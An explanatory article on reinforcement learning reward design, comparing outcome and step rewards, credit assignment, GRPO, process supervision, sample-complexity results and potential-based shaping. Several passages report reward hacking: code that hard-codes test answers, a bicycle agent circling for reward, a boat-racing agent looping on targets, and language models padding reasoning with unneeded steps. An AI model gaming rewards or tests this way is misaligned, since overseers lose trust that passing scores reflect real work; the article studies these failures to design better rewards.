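# Rewarding intermediate steps or only outcomes: easier credit assignment against fidelity to the goal

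## Outcome rewards, step rewards and the credit assignment problem

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent tries something, receives a score for what it did, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Engineers have used it to build programs that play Go and control robots, and more recently to train language models to act as assistants, solve mathematical problems and write software. Most of these tasks take many steps, so someone has to decide whether to score the finished result or each step along the way. Scoring each step makes it easier to learn which actions mattered, but it also builds into the training someone's opinion of how the task should be done, and that opinion can be wrong.

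### States, actions and returns

The standard description of a task divides it into steps. At step t the agent is in a state sₜ, which contains the information relevant to what happens next, such as the position on a chessboard or the prompt and everything a language model has written so far. The agent takes an action aₜ, the state changes, and the agent receives a single number as its reward, rₜ = r(sₜ, aₜ). The reward comes from an overseer, which may be a person, a program or another model. The agent chooses actions according to its policy π(a|s), which gives the probability of taking action a in state s. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training adjusts its weights.

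An action has no fixed size. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, describes two common choices. When a model reasons to an answer in a single response, each token (a word or part of one) counts as an action. When a model uses tools, each action is a complete reply, after which a web page loads or a program runs and the model receives the result.

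Training aims to raise the return, which adds up the rewards from the present step onward:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 to 1, and a reward that arrives k steps later is multiplied by γᵏ. With γ = 1, every later reward counts in full. With γ = 0.9, a reward 50 steps away counts for about half a percent of its full value, and with γ = 0, only the present reward counts.

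The value function V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s] is the return to expect from state s if the agent keeps following its policy. A close relative, Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a], is the return to expect if the agent first takes action a and follows its policy after that. The difference between them is the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

A positive advantage means that an action does better than the policy's average in that state. Learning algorithms make such actions more likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely. But the true advantages are unknown, so the algorithm has to estimate them from rewards.

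### Fifty steps and one score

Suppose an agent takes 50 steps trying to repair a faulty program, opening files, editing lines and running parts of the code. After the last step, the overseer runs a set of tests and gives a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. The first 49 steps each receive a reward of 0. This is an outcome reward, a single score given at the end for the whole attempt.

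Suppose an agent's attempt passes. It found the real cause of the fault at step 12, but spent steps 20 to 30 on a detour that it later had to undo. The final reward of 1 does not distinguish the useful step from the detour. Credit assignment is the problem of working out which of the many actions caused the good or bad result.

Repeated attempts make credit assignment easier, but slowly. Suppose the agent finds the right cause at step 12 in half of its attempts, then succeeds 60% of the time when it has found it and 40% of the time when it hasn't. The value of the state just before step 12 is then 0.5, and the right diagnosis has an advantage of 0.1. But each attempt returns only a 0 or a 1, and luck in the other steps can easily hide a difference that small. It takes roughly a hundred attempts for the gap between 60% and 40% to reach two standard errors, and this measures the effect of only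 one decision out of fifty. A reviewer who could recognize a correct diagnosis would supply the same information with a single score at step 12.

Minsky (1961) discussed this problem in *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence*. He imagined a complex task, such as winning a game of chess, that involves a million decisions, and asked whether each decision could receive a millionth of the credit. He thought this worked only where the decisions were largely independent, and that machines built this way were therefore weak at solving problems. His example was a system by Friedberg that generated random programs of 64 instructions and, whenever one worked, reinforced the individual instructions in it. The system learned some extremely simple tasks, but took about a thousand times longer than pure chance would have. Minsky also quoted Allen Newell, who doubted that "win, lose, or draw" gave a program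 enough information to learn anything in the time available. Newell wanted to break the game into goals and reinforce the subgoals that led to success, and Minsky agreed.

Newell's doubt has turned out to be too strong. Zhang recounts that rewarding only correct final answers was enough to get DeepSeek-R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, to produce long chains of reasoning. But the attempts keep getting longer. A solution to a school-level word problem takes about 500 tokens, while DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. Agents that use tools typically take from 10 to more than 100 turns, and in one software-repair set-up they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. The 50-step repair job is therefore ordinary. If the only reward is a single final score, one wrong tool call at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of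 sound actions after it.

Length is only part of the problem in the repair job, where rewards are both delayed and sparse. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) lists delayed rewards, which make an early action's influence look faint, separately from sparse rewards, which are zero nearly all the time.

### How GRPO spreads the credit

A common training method for language models, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), makes the problem easy to see. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it. For each question the policy writes a group of separate attempts, and each attempt receives an outcome reward R. The method then computes

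A = (R − group mean) / group standard deviation

and gives this one number to every token of the attempt as its advantage.

If two of eight attempts at the repair job pass, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so a passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.73 and a failing one about −0.58. In the passing attempt described above, the diagnosis at step 12 and every step of the pointless detour get the same +1.73. *VeriGate* (2026), which proposes a remedy, observes that GRPO with outcome rewards has no explicit mechanism for step-level credit. If all eight attempts fail, every reward equals the mean and the group gives no signal about what to do better.

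Equal credit is crude but can still work. Useful steps appear more often in attempts that pass than in those that fail, so over many groups the updates in their favour slowly add up, though they are noisy. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), tries to reduce the noise by training a second network to estimate the value function, which lets different tokens in the same attempt receive different advantages. *DeepSeekMath* drops that network because it is typically about as large as the policy and is hard to make accurate at every token when the reward arrives only at the last one. GRPO instead compares each attempt's reward with the group average.

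GRPO also has a version for step rewards, which score individual intermediate actions or reasoning steps. A model scores each step of each attempt, and the method normalizes these scores across the group. A token's advantage is the sum of the normalized scores for the steps that end at or after it, so a high score at step 40 also raises the credit for what the agent did at step 12.

### Judging steps and judging results

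Outcome supervision trains a model on judgements of its results, and process supervision trains it on judgements of its intermediate steps. Either kind of judgement can come from a person or from a trained model. An outcome reward model (ORM) scores a finished solution as a whole, while a process reward model (PRM), or step-level reward model, scores each step. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) argued that scoring steps has a safety benefit besides any gain in accuracy, because it directly trains a model to produce reasoning that people endorse.

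The value of that endorsement depends on the task. In school mathematics, a step is usually right or wrong, and a competent reader can tell which. In the repair job, a reviewer who scores step 12 has to guess whether the action will be useful. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) bases a training method on such guesses. Its step reward, called approval, reflects how useful the overseer expects the action to be later. A reviewer who wrongly believes the fault is in the database will disapprove of the correct diagnosis.

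Fidelity is how closely the behaviour that earns the most training reward matches what the overseer ultimately wants. Low fidelity makes reward hacking more likely, in which an agent earns high reward in a way that the designer would reject if they understood it. Outcome rewards can also be hacked. If the tests in the repair job check only ten inputs, code that stores the ten expected answers will pass them without repairing anything.

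The tradeoff, then, is that step rewards make it easier to learn which actions mattered, but they tie the best-scoring behaviour to the overseer's view of how to do the task. Outcome rewards leave the method open, so the agent can find better ones than the overseer knows, but learning is slower and everything rests on the final measurement. (One special form of step reward, potential-based shaping, leaves the best full-horizon policy unchanged.)

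### Three separate choices

A designer deciding between process and outcome has at least three choices to make, and can make each independently, though people often speak of them as one.

How often a score arrives is separate from the optimization horizon, which is the number of steps ahead from which rewards can reinforce the present action during training. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action with the highest sum of present reward and expected later rewards. Myopic training cuts the horizon to one step, equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to 0, so only the reward for step 12 can reinforce the action at step 12. Frequent scores do not imply a short horizon, as the step-reward version of GRPO shows. In its survey of training methods, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) makes a similar distinction between how far back reward information travels and how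 finely a method measures each action's influence.

The remaining choice is whether the score depends on observed results. A person can score step 12 by reading it and thinking about where it leads. A program can instead run many rollouts, in which a policy continues from step 12 to the end, and count how often the tests pass. Both methods give one number per step, but every gap in the tests carries over to the rollout score. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require that approval not depend on directly observing an action's consequences.

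| Scheme | How often a score arrives | How far ahead rewards count | Does the score depend on observed results? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-only reward | Once, at the end | The whole task | Yes |
| Step-level reward model | Every step | Usually the whole task | No if people judged the steps it learned from, yes if rollouts supplied the labels |
| Human feedback on recent actions | Every action or every few actions | Often one step, sometimes more | On immediate effects, but not on the final result |
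| Myopic training on approval | Every step | One step | No |

For the row on human feedback, Farquhar and colleagues cite earlier research which found that such feedback often contains foresight, and that an advantage function, A, can describe it. A trainer who praises an action with later steps in mind is giving something closer to A than to a plain reward r, so a one-step horizon can be enough.

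The horizon also affects how much damage a mistaken overseer can do. In the earlier example, the reviewer suspects the database and marks down step 12. If the agent also receives a large reward for passing the tests, and the horizon covers the whole task, training can still teach it to accept the low mark in order to pass them. With a one-step horizon, training cannot teach this, and the agent learns the reviewer's error. The one-step horizon also removes any incentive to prepare a trick at step 12 that earns reward at step 50, which is the protection *MONA* is designed to provide.

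### Reward the goal, or supervise the process?

Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, advise designers to use the reward to tell an agent what to achieve, not how to achieve it. A chess program, for example, should be rewarded only for winning, not for capturing pieces or controlling the centre of the board, because it might otherwise learn to capture pieces even when that loses the game. They think prior knowledge belongs in the initial policy or the initial value function estimate, where later experience can correct it. Minsky, though sympathetic to subgoals, similarly warned that the values of machines that learn to reward themselves for partial progress might drift away from anything useful.

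Sutton and Barto qualify the advice. They acknowledge that an agent may wander for a long time without receiving any reward. They also describe experiments in which an agent with limited time, information or computing power came closer to the designer's goal when it was rewarded for something other than that goal. They note that animals evolved a liking for certain tastes rather than the ability to sense the nutritional value of most foods directly.

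*Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 essay by Ought, the organization that built the AI research assistant Elicit, makes the opposite case. Ought places machine learning systems on a spectrum. At one end, people build systems from steps they understand and supervise directly; at the other, training optimizes the whole system for final results. Ought points out that people already often rely on process. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan, not because they had watched many similar telescopes unfold.

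Ought makes two arguments for rewarding process. First, for some important tasks, such as forecasting the effects of a policy decades ahead, outcome data is difficult or impossible to get, so there is little to train on. Second, when outcomes can be measured, the measure is a proxy that a capable enough system will eventually game, by compromising sensors or corrupting institutions if that is an easier way to score highly. In the essay's example, an outcome-based business adviser learns from decisions that look good in hindsight, judged by returns, while a process-based one learns from decisions that look good in foresight to a human supervisor, who uses AI tools to help evaluate them.

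Ought concedes that training a system end to end almost always improves it on any single metric, and that end-to-end systems displaced more structured ones in computer vision and language processing. It expects constant pressure toward end-to-end training, and admits that keeping a system process-based would be harder than keeping one outcome-based.

Much of the disagreement is about whether to put more trust in the final score or in people's judgement of the steps. In chess the final score is exactly what the designer wants, while human ideas about good moves are fallible, so Sutton and Barto's advice fits. A thirty-year forecast can't be scored in time to be useful, which is the situation Ought has in mind. The repair job falls between the two, because the tests catch most faults and the reviewers are usually right about step 12.

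## How much step rewards ease learning

How much step rewards help depends largely on how the steps combine into a result. Two small calculations give very different answers.

Suppose first that the result is the sum of contributions from H steps, and that each contribution varies between attempts with variance σ², independently of the others. A learning algorithm that receives a single step's contribution has to average away noise of variance σ². One that receives only the total has to average away the noise of all H steps, which has variance Hσ². The number of attempts needed for a given precision is proportional to the variance, so estimating one step's contribution from the total takes about H times as many attempts. In a 50-step task, an estimate that needs 20 attempts with step rewards needs about 1,000 with only the total.

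Suppose an attempt succeeds only if every step does, and each step succeeds with probability 0.9. A 20-step attempt then succeeds about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰) and a 50-step attempt about 0.5% of the time (0.9⁵⁰). If GRPO sampled 50-step attempts in groups of eight, about 96% of the groups would contain only failures and give no learning signal.

The rare successes also provide little information about any single step. Suppose one method for step 12 works 90% of the time and another always works. An overseer who correctly scores step 12 can tell them apart, at two standard errors, after about 36 attempts with each. The whole task succeeds 0.52% of the time with the first method and 0.57% with the second, so an overseer who scores only final results needs about 130,000 attempts with each. In a 20-step task, that overseer would need about 4,900.

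### Recovering step rewards from totals

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) studied a learner that cannot collect new data. It has n recorded attempts by an old policy, π_off. Each record lists the states and actions but gives only one score, R, between 0 and 1, which is the sum of the true step rewards r*(s, a). The learner also has a set of candidate reward functions, 𝓡, that includes r*.

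The method is ordinary least-squares regression. The learner picks the candidate r̂ whose step rewards best add up to the recorded totals, which means minimizing

Σ (r(s₁, a₁) + … + r(s_H, a_H) − R)²

over part of the recorded attempts. It then uses r̂ to fill in the missing step rewards in the rest, and passes the completed records to any algorithm that normally learns from step rewards.

The difficulty is that r̂ fits the attempts that the old policy made, while the learner wants to evaluate a new policy π that behaves differently. The old data have to cover what π would do, and there are two ways to measure this coverage. Trajectory concentrability compares the probabilities of whole attempts τ:

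C_traj = max over τ of P_π(τ) / P_off(τ)

State-action concentrability compares the probabilities of single situations and choices:

C_sa = max over all steps and all (s, a) of P_π(s, a) / P_off(s, a)

Suppose the old policy chose at random between two actions at each of 50 steps, and the new policy always takes the first. If the state records only the step number, each of the new policy's choices appears in half of the old attempts, so C_sa is 2. But its full sequence of 50 choices appears only once in 2⁵⁰ attempts, so C_traj is about 10¹⁵.

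The main theorem uses the smaller number. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy π satisfies

|J_r̂(π) − J(π)| ≲ H^(3/2) · √(C_sa · log(|𝓡|/δ) / n)

Here J(π) is the expected total reward of π, J_r̂(π) is the same quantity computed with the estimated rewards, |𝓡| is the number of candidates, and ≲ hides a constant. To reduce the error to ε, the learner needs a number of attempts proportional to H³ · C_sa / ε² times the logarithm. This number grows polynomially, not exponentially, with the length of the task.

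The result is surprising because errors in r̂ can cancel. A candidate that overrates step 12 by 0.3 and underrates step 30 by 0.3 still matches the total for every sequence that contains both errors. A new policy might produce sequences that contain only one of them. Preventing this seems to require old data that covers whole sequences, which would bring back the dependence on C_traj.

Jia and colleagues rule this out with their Change of Trajectory Measure Lemma. Let f(τ) be the error of r̂ summed over an attempt. By the lemma, the average of f(τ)² under the new policy is at most about H³ · C_sa times its average under the old one, up to logarithmic factors.

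The proof relies on the Markov property, which means that the future depends on the past only through the current state. Among old attempts that pass through the same state, the error after that state therefore cannot systematically offset differences in the error before it. If the earlier error varied between attempts, the total error would vary too. But the regression has made the total errors small, so the error before the state must be nearly the same however the agent reached it, and the error after it nearly the same however the agent continues. Only rarely visited states can be exceptions, and the new policy visits those at most C_sa times as often as the old one did. Some errors can still cancel, but they also cancel for the new policy, so the learner can predict totals correctly without finding the true reward of each step.

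Jia and colleagues conclude that if outcome supervision does worse in practice, the likely cause is the algorithms and not a lack of information in the data. (They also prove that the advantage function of any policy can serve as a step reward.)

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated more exactly how many more attempts learning takes without step rewards. If each step reward is between 0 and 1, so that the total is at most H, learning from totals takes about H⁴/ε² attempts when coverage is good. They prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. The known lower bound for learning from step rewards is H³/ε², so they put the increase at one factor of H, the same as in the first calculation. Their hard example is a chain with one state per step, two actions and no randomness in the transitions,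 so the difficulty comes only from combining H rewards into one number. Much the same guarantee holds if the overseer only reports which of two attempts was better.

### When the data do not cover the new policy

Good coverage is a strong assumption for language models. In the 50-step example, C_sa was small because the state recorded only the step number, so many different histories led to the same state. A language model's state usually contains everything written so far, so different histories never lead to the same state, and the last state identifies the whole attempt. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that state-action concentrability essentially reduces to trajectory concentrability in this case. The theorem still holds, but C_sa can be as large as 10¹⁵. The theorem's guarantee is much more useful for a system such as a robot, which can reach the same position by many routes.

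The theorem also assumes the data has already been collected, whereas an agent in training usually collects its own. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) showed in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* that fitting the rewards first, as in the offline method, can fail in this setting. In their example, the agent takes one step and then chooses between actions a and b. The true rewards are 0.20 for the first step, then 0.20 for a or 0.19 for b. A wrong estimate assigns 0 to the first step, then 0.38 to a or 0.39 to b. Both sets of rewards give a total of 0.39 when the agent takes b. If the regression settles on the wrong estimate, the agent keeps choosing b and never sees the total of 0.40 from a that would reveal the error.

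Their own algorithm avoids this problem by estimating rewards and values together, favouring combinations that predict a high return. It needs about C_cov · H³/ε² attempts, multiplied by a term for the complexity of the candidate functions. The coverability C_cov measures how well the best possible dataset could cover all the policies considered. When it is small, learning from outcomes takes only about H times as many attempts as a comparable algorithm needs with step rewards.

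When coverability is large, the gap can be exponential, even in a task of two steps. Chen and colleagues construct a game in which the agent has to find a hidden direction in d-dimensional space. Its first action is a guess, and x measures how closely the guess matches the target, with x = 1 for an exact hit. The rewards are

first step: (1 + x)/3, plus a bonus for an exact hit

second step: (1 − x)/3

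An agent that sees both rewards learns after every guess how close it was, and can home in on the target in about d²/ε² attempts. If it sees only the total, x cancels out and every wrong guess scores exactly 2/3, so it has to try the possible directions one by one, and their number grows exponentially with d. The exact cancellation is artificial. The example does not contradict the positive result, because each guess leads to its own state and no dataset of reasonable size could cover them all.

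### When every step has to succeed

The theorem of Jia and colleagues also requires the outcome to be a sum of step rewards. Ren and Xie replaced the sum with a product of step rewards that are each 0 or 1, so the outcome is 1 only if every step reward is 1. They proved that a learner with recorded outcomes may then need on the order of 2^H attempts, even with C_sa at most 2 and deterministic transitions. As with a combination lock, nearly all recorded attempts fail, and a failure does not show which steps were right.

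A designer could turn the product back into a sum by recording in the state whether everything has gone right so far, and giving a reward of 1 at the last step if it has. But random attempts almost never reach the end in that state, so C_sa becomes exponentially large instead.

However, training a language model rarely starts from random choices. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) analysed a simplified language model in which only the final layer learns. The model has to produce one correct response of N tokens, choosing each from k possibilities. With outcome rewards, the number of reward evaluations needed grows roughly as 1/α, where α is the chance that the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) already gives the correct response. If α is 1%, this number is manageable. If the base model does no better than chance, α is 1/k^N, and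 learning from outcomes is impractical for long responses.

With step rewards, a learner that can check after each token whether the response is still correct needs about N · k checks in the worst case, apart from terms shared with outcome rewards. With N = 20 and k = 10, that is 200 checks, compared with 10²⁰ when only the outcome is rewarded. The base model can also be less skilled, because it only needs some chance of producing the next correct token. A comparison of the open language model Qwen3-8B with its base version fits the theory. On 500 mathematics problems, the fully trained model generally had a better chance of answering correctly, but both models had an estimated chance of zero on the hardest problems.

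Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu say their result is compatible with that of Jia and colleagues because recorded total rewards may be enough to estimate the reward function, but finding a high-scoring response can still take exponentially many tries. This holds even when the learner tests its tries against the estimate.

### How the signal from an early step fades

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, considers tasks in which later steps can repair or undo earlier ones. In the repair job from the previous section, suppose the agent is on either the right track or the wrong one, with a 5% chance of switching at each step. The more steps follow step 12, the less the final result depends on which track the agent was on at that point.

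The analysis measures the difference between two possibilities, such as "step t was sound" and "step t contained an error", by their χ²-divergence. Telling two distributions apart takes a number of observations roughly proportional to 1 divided by this quantity. Call it Δ² immediately after step t. Each later step preserves at most a fraction η of it, and for switching with probability p, η = (1 − 2p)², which is 0.81 in the example. By the end, at most η^(H−t) · Δ² is left. When this is small, a test that may err with total probability q needs

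n ≥ (1 − q)² / (η^(H−t) · Δ²)

final results. For step 12 of 50, with η = 0.81 and Δ² = 0.1, that is at least about 30,000 attempts if q is small.

Turned around, the formula gives the critical horizon, the greatest distance from the end at which n results can still reveal whether a step was sound:

H_crit ≈ ln(n · Δ²) / ln(1/η)

With a million attempts and Δ² = 0.1, it is about 110 steps for η = 0.9 but only 32 for η = 0.7. More attempts hardly help, since doubling their number at η = 0.9 adds fewer than seven steps. Running many attempts from the same starting point helps even less, because they tend to contain the same mistakes. If their results have a correlation of 0.2, 500 attempts give only about as much information as five independent ones. On school-level word problems, Emadi measured a correlation of about 0.49 between a language model's attempts, so any number of them gives at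 most about as much information as two independent ones.

Occasional step labels are much more effective. The signal from a correct label at a later step has a shorter distance to travel than the signal from the final result. If the signal fades at the same rate throughout, evenly spaced labels are best. For a 50-step task with η = 0.7 and Δ² = 0.1, the formula gives a minimum of 560 million attempts to judge the hardest step without any labels. One label halfway reduces this to about 75,000, and a label every ten steps to about 350. So a designer may get most of the benefit without scoring every step. As the task length H grows, though, the number of labels must grow almost in proportion to keep the number of attempts from growing exponentially.

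Emadi attributes the difference from Jia and colleagues to coverage, arguing that concentrability grows exponentially when every step may fail. This explanation is right for the combination lock but not for the two-track example, where an agent that keeps switching spends plenty of time on both tracks and the old data cover both well.

The better explanation there is that the two results concern different problems. Emadi's test judges one early step from final results alone. The learner in the theorem also has the recorded states, so it can find out which late states lead to success, then which earlier states lead to those, and so on back to the start. It also only has to get the total nearly right. If a mistake at step 12 hardly changes the pass rate, leaving it uncorrected does little harm at first, though it may do more once the agent has learned to stay on the right track. To pass credit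 back this way in a language model, the learner must also recognize which of countless different texts count as being on the same track.

### Correct step rewards

Even accurate step labels can train a model toward the wrong goal if the designer adds them up. In Emadi's example, a 100-step process gets each step right 99% of the time. It averages 99 correct steps, but gets all 100 right only 37% of the time. Of 50 chains of reasoning a language model wrote for school-level problems, 16% had at least four-fifths of their steps right but still ended in a wrong answer.

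More importantly, all these comparisons assume that the step rewards are correct. Jia and colleagues' step-reward data contain the true rewards. The checker in Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's model has access to the correct response, and Emadi's labels record whether each step was valid. The theorems therefore show how much easier learning becomes with a reliable overseer, but they do not cover a mistaken one. Collecting more scores from the reviewer who wrongly suspects the database would not reveal the mistake.

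## When step rewards change what is learned

*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes a way to add step rewards that leaves the best policy unchanged, no matter how wrong the overseer's opinion is. This works only if training counts the rewards of the whole task. With a shorter optimization horizon, the overseer's mistakes can determine what the agent learns.

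### Potential-based shaping

The overseer gives each state s a score Φ(s), its potential, which might be an estimate of how close the state is to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the training reward

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

instead of r. The agent gains when it enters a state with a high potential and pays the gain back when it leaves. Adding rewards to guide learning goes by the name of reward shaping, and this version is potential-based shaping.

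Over three steps, the extra rewards, discounted in the usual way, add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Φ(s₁) and Φ(s₂) each appear twice with opposite signs, so they cancel. Over T steps, this telescoping sum leaves only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the designer sets the potential to 0 wherever the task ends, the first term disappears too. The agent cannot change where it started, so shaping shifts every policy's return by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), and the best policy stays the best even if Φ is inaccurate.

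For example, suppose an agent can reach a goal by two routes. Each move costs 1, the goal pays 10, and there is no discounting. Route A takes four moves, for a total of 6, and route B takes two, for a total of 8. An accurate potential for each stop is the reward still to come from there, which is 7, 8 and 9 for the three stops on A and 9 for the single stop on B. But the overseer does not know that B is a shortcut, and gives its stop only 5. With a potential of 6 at the start and 0 at the goal, the agent receives these rewards:

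| Route | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 + 7 − 6 = 0 | −1 + 8 − 7 = 0 | −1 + 9 − 8 = 0 | −1 + 10 − 9 = 0 | 0 |
| B | −1 + 5 − 6 = −2 | −1 + 10 − 5 = 4 | | | 2 |

The overseer's mistake makes the first move on B look bad, but the second move makes up for it. Shaping lowers both totals by 6, so B is still ahead by 2.

A similar result holds for each action. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the theorem, gives Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Φ(s) for any policy, where Q′ is the expected return with shaping. Shaping shifts the value of every action in a state by the same amount, so the advantages do not change. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues, 2024) points out that in methods that adjust the policy directly, the potential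 works as a baseline, much like the group average in GRPO. It affects how noisy the updates are, but not their average direction.

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for methods that learn action values, shaping has the same effect on learning as starting from value estimates based on Φ. The overseer's opinion then serves as an initial estimate that experience can correct, and Sutton and Barto thought prior knowledge belonged in such initial estimates.

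Ng and colleagues also proved that any change without the potential form, other than rescaling the original reward, can make a worse policy look best in some task, unless the designer knows more about how the task works.

### Bonuses that the agent never pays back

In the two-route example, a single bonus is enough to make the worse route score higher. If the overseer gives a bonus of 3 for reaching the first stop on A and never deducts it later, A totals 9 and beats B's 8. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies rewards written by language models, notes that even one-time bonuses like this can change which attempt scores best. Bonuses that repeat at every step are a bigger problem because they can favour longer attempts or a delayed ending.

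In the classic example, *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm wanted an agent to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In a passage quoted by Klassen, they explain that they at first rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, earning a reward on each stretch towards the goal and no penalty on each stretch back.

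Klassen reduces the problem to a chain of four places leading to a goal with a reward of 100. Each move has a reward of −1, and the designer adds 3 for every move toward the goal. A step forward then earns 2 and a step back earns −1, so each round trip earns 1. Without discounting, an agent that goes back and forth for long enough collects more than the goal's reward. If the designer instead gives the four places potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, a step forward still earns 2, but a step back earns −4. Each round trip then earns −2, as it did before shaping.

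Commercial games can have the same flaw. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course and not for progress. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and keep hitting three targets as they reappeared. It scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race.

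A recent experiment isolated the effect of paying the bonus back. Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, trained agents with PPO to cross a small grid, blocked either by a wall or by a line of lava with one opening. Some agents received potential-based rewards computed from the straight-line distance to the goal. Others received a bonus from the same distance, but only for getting closer, with nothing deducted for moving away:

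max(0, Φ(s′) − Φ(s))

None of the 20 runs with the one-sided bonus learned the task, and the final policies looped in almost every attempt. An agent that keeps stepping back and forth between two neighbouring squares can earn up to about 2.0 in discounted reward, roughly as much as reaching the goal. Each round trip takes six actions, including the turns. With potential-based rewards computed from the same distances, the agents reached the goal in 97% of final tests on the wall task and 61% on the lava task.

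Language models that write out their reasoning can do something similar. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, cites several studies in which models trained on mathematics added many correct but unnecessary steps without getting more answers right. If training adds up the step scores and every sound step scores 0.9, padding a solution from 10 steps to 20 raises its total from 9 to 18. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* cites research that identified this summing as a primary cause of reward hacking with step-level reward models. Using the lowest of the remaining scores instead of their sum reduced the problem substantially.

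Another remedy uses differences between scores, as potential-based shaping does, but does not give the same guarantee. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024), the reward for a step is its own score minus the score of the next step. The later scores cancel, so padding no longer pays. For every step but the last, what remains is

α · (score of the present step) + (reward for a correct final answer)

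where α sets the weight of the step scores. In potential-based shaping, the remaining term is −Φ(s), which depends only on the situation before the action. Here it is the score of the action itself, so an overseer who misjudges a step can still make the wrong one look best. In effect, the step scores have an optimization horizon of one step, while the final answer counts over the whole attempt.

### Conditions on the guarantee

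Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy unchanged only under certain conditions, which designers can easily break. For example, if an episode runs out of time while the agent is in a state with non-zero potential, the return keeps the term γᵀΦ(s_T), which depends on that state. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) explains that this can change the best policy, and that setting the last state's potential to 0 fixes the problem.

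A long enough time limit also solves the problem, because discounting makes the leftover term small. Canonaco and colleagues calculated how long is enough. If rewards lie between 0 and R, and potentials between 0 and Φ_max, the best policy stays the best when the limit H satisfies

H > log_γ [ gap / (Φ_max + R/(1 − γ)) ]

where the gap is the difference in expected return between the best policy and the second best. With γ = 0.9, R = 1, Φ_max = 10 and a gap of 0.5, the limit has to exceed 35 steps. If the gap is only 0.05, it has to be at least 57. They also show that the leftover term does no harm in tasks where the only aim is to reach a goal, as long as the policies under comparison reach it in time.

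The potential also has to depend only on the state. If it depends on the action as well, as in Φ(s, a), shaping shifts the learned values of actions in the same state by different amounts. The designer then has to correct for this, as *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) points out. The original theorem also assumes that Φ stays fixed during training, but Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that current systems often revise their guidance as they learn. Work since the original theorem has extended the guarantee to potentials that change over time, but not to arbitrary changing bonuses.

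Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that shaping doesn't change which policy is best, and training may still fail to find that policy. When Khabibullaev and Dandekar used the length of the shortest walkable path as the potential, agents learned the lava task much faster than without shaping. The straight-line distance, which ignores obstacles, gave no clear benefit. On the wall task, with a narrower field of view, 3 of 10 runs with the walkable-path potential never learned the task, while all 10 runs without shaping did.

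The straight-line potential also led to more deaths early on. In the first 500,000 training steps, 53% of attempts ended in the lava, compared with 23% without shaping. This happened because the potential is set to 0 wherever an attempt ends. It was negative everywhere else, so falling into the lava raised it immediately. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava gave an extra reward of about 0.5, while the best step towards the goal gave about 0.12. Over a whole attempt the extra rewards add up to the same total either way, so dying is never the best policy, but an agent that learned only from the next reward would walk into the lava.

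### What remains when the horizon is short

When training counts only the next k rewards, the telescoping sum stops early. The agent then learns to maximize

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏΦ(sₖ) − Φ(s₀)

The starting potential is the same for every choice, but Φ(sₖ), the overseer's score for the state the agent reaches after k steps, does not cancel. A time limit leaves a term like this once per attempt, while a short optimization horizon leaves one at every decision, and that term is small only if k is large.

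With a one-step horizon, the agent chooses the action with the highest r + γΦ(s′). In the two-route example, the first move on either route has a reward of −1, and the overseer scores the first stop on A at 7 and the stop on B at 5. The totals are therefore 6 for A and 4 for B, so the agent picks A. With a two-step horizon, A's two moves give −2 and the overseer estimates that 8 is still to come, for a total of 6. B reaches the goal within the two steps, for a total of −2 + 10 = 8. The agent now picks B, because the overseer's mistaken score for the stop on B cancels out.

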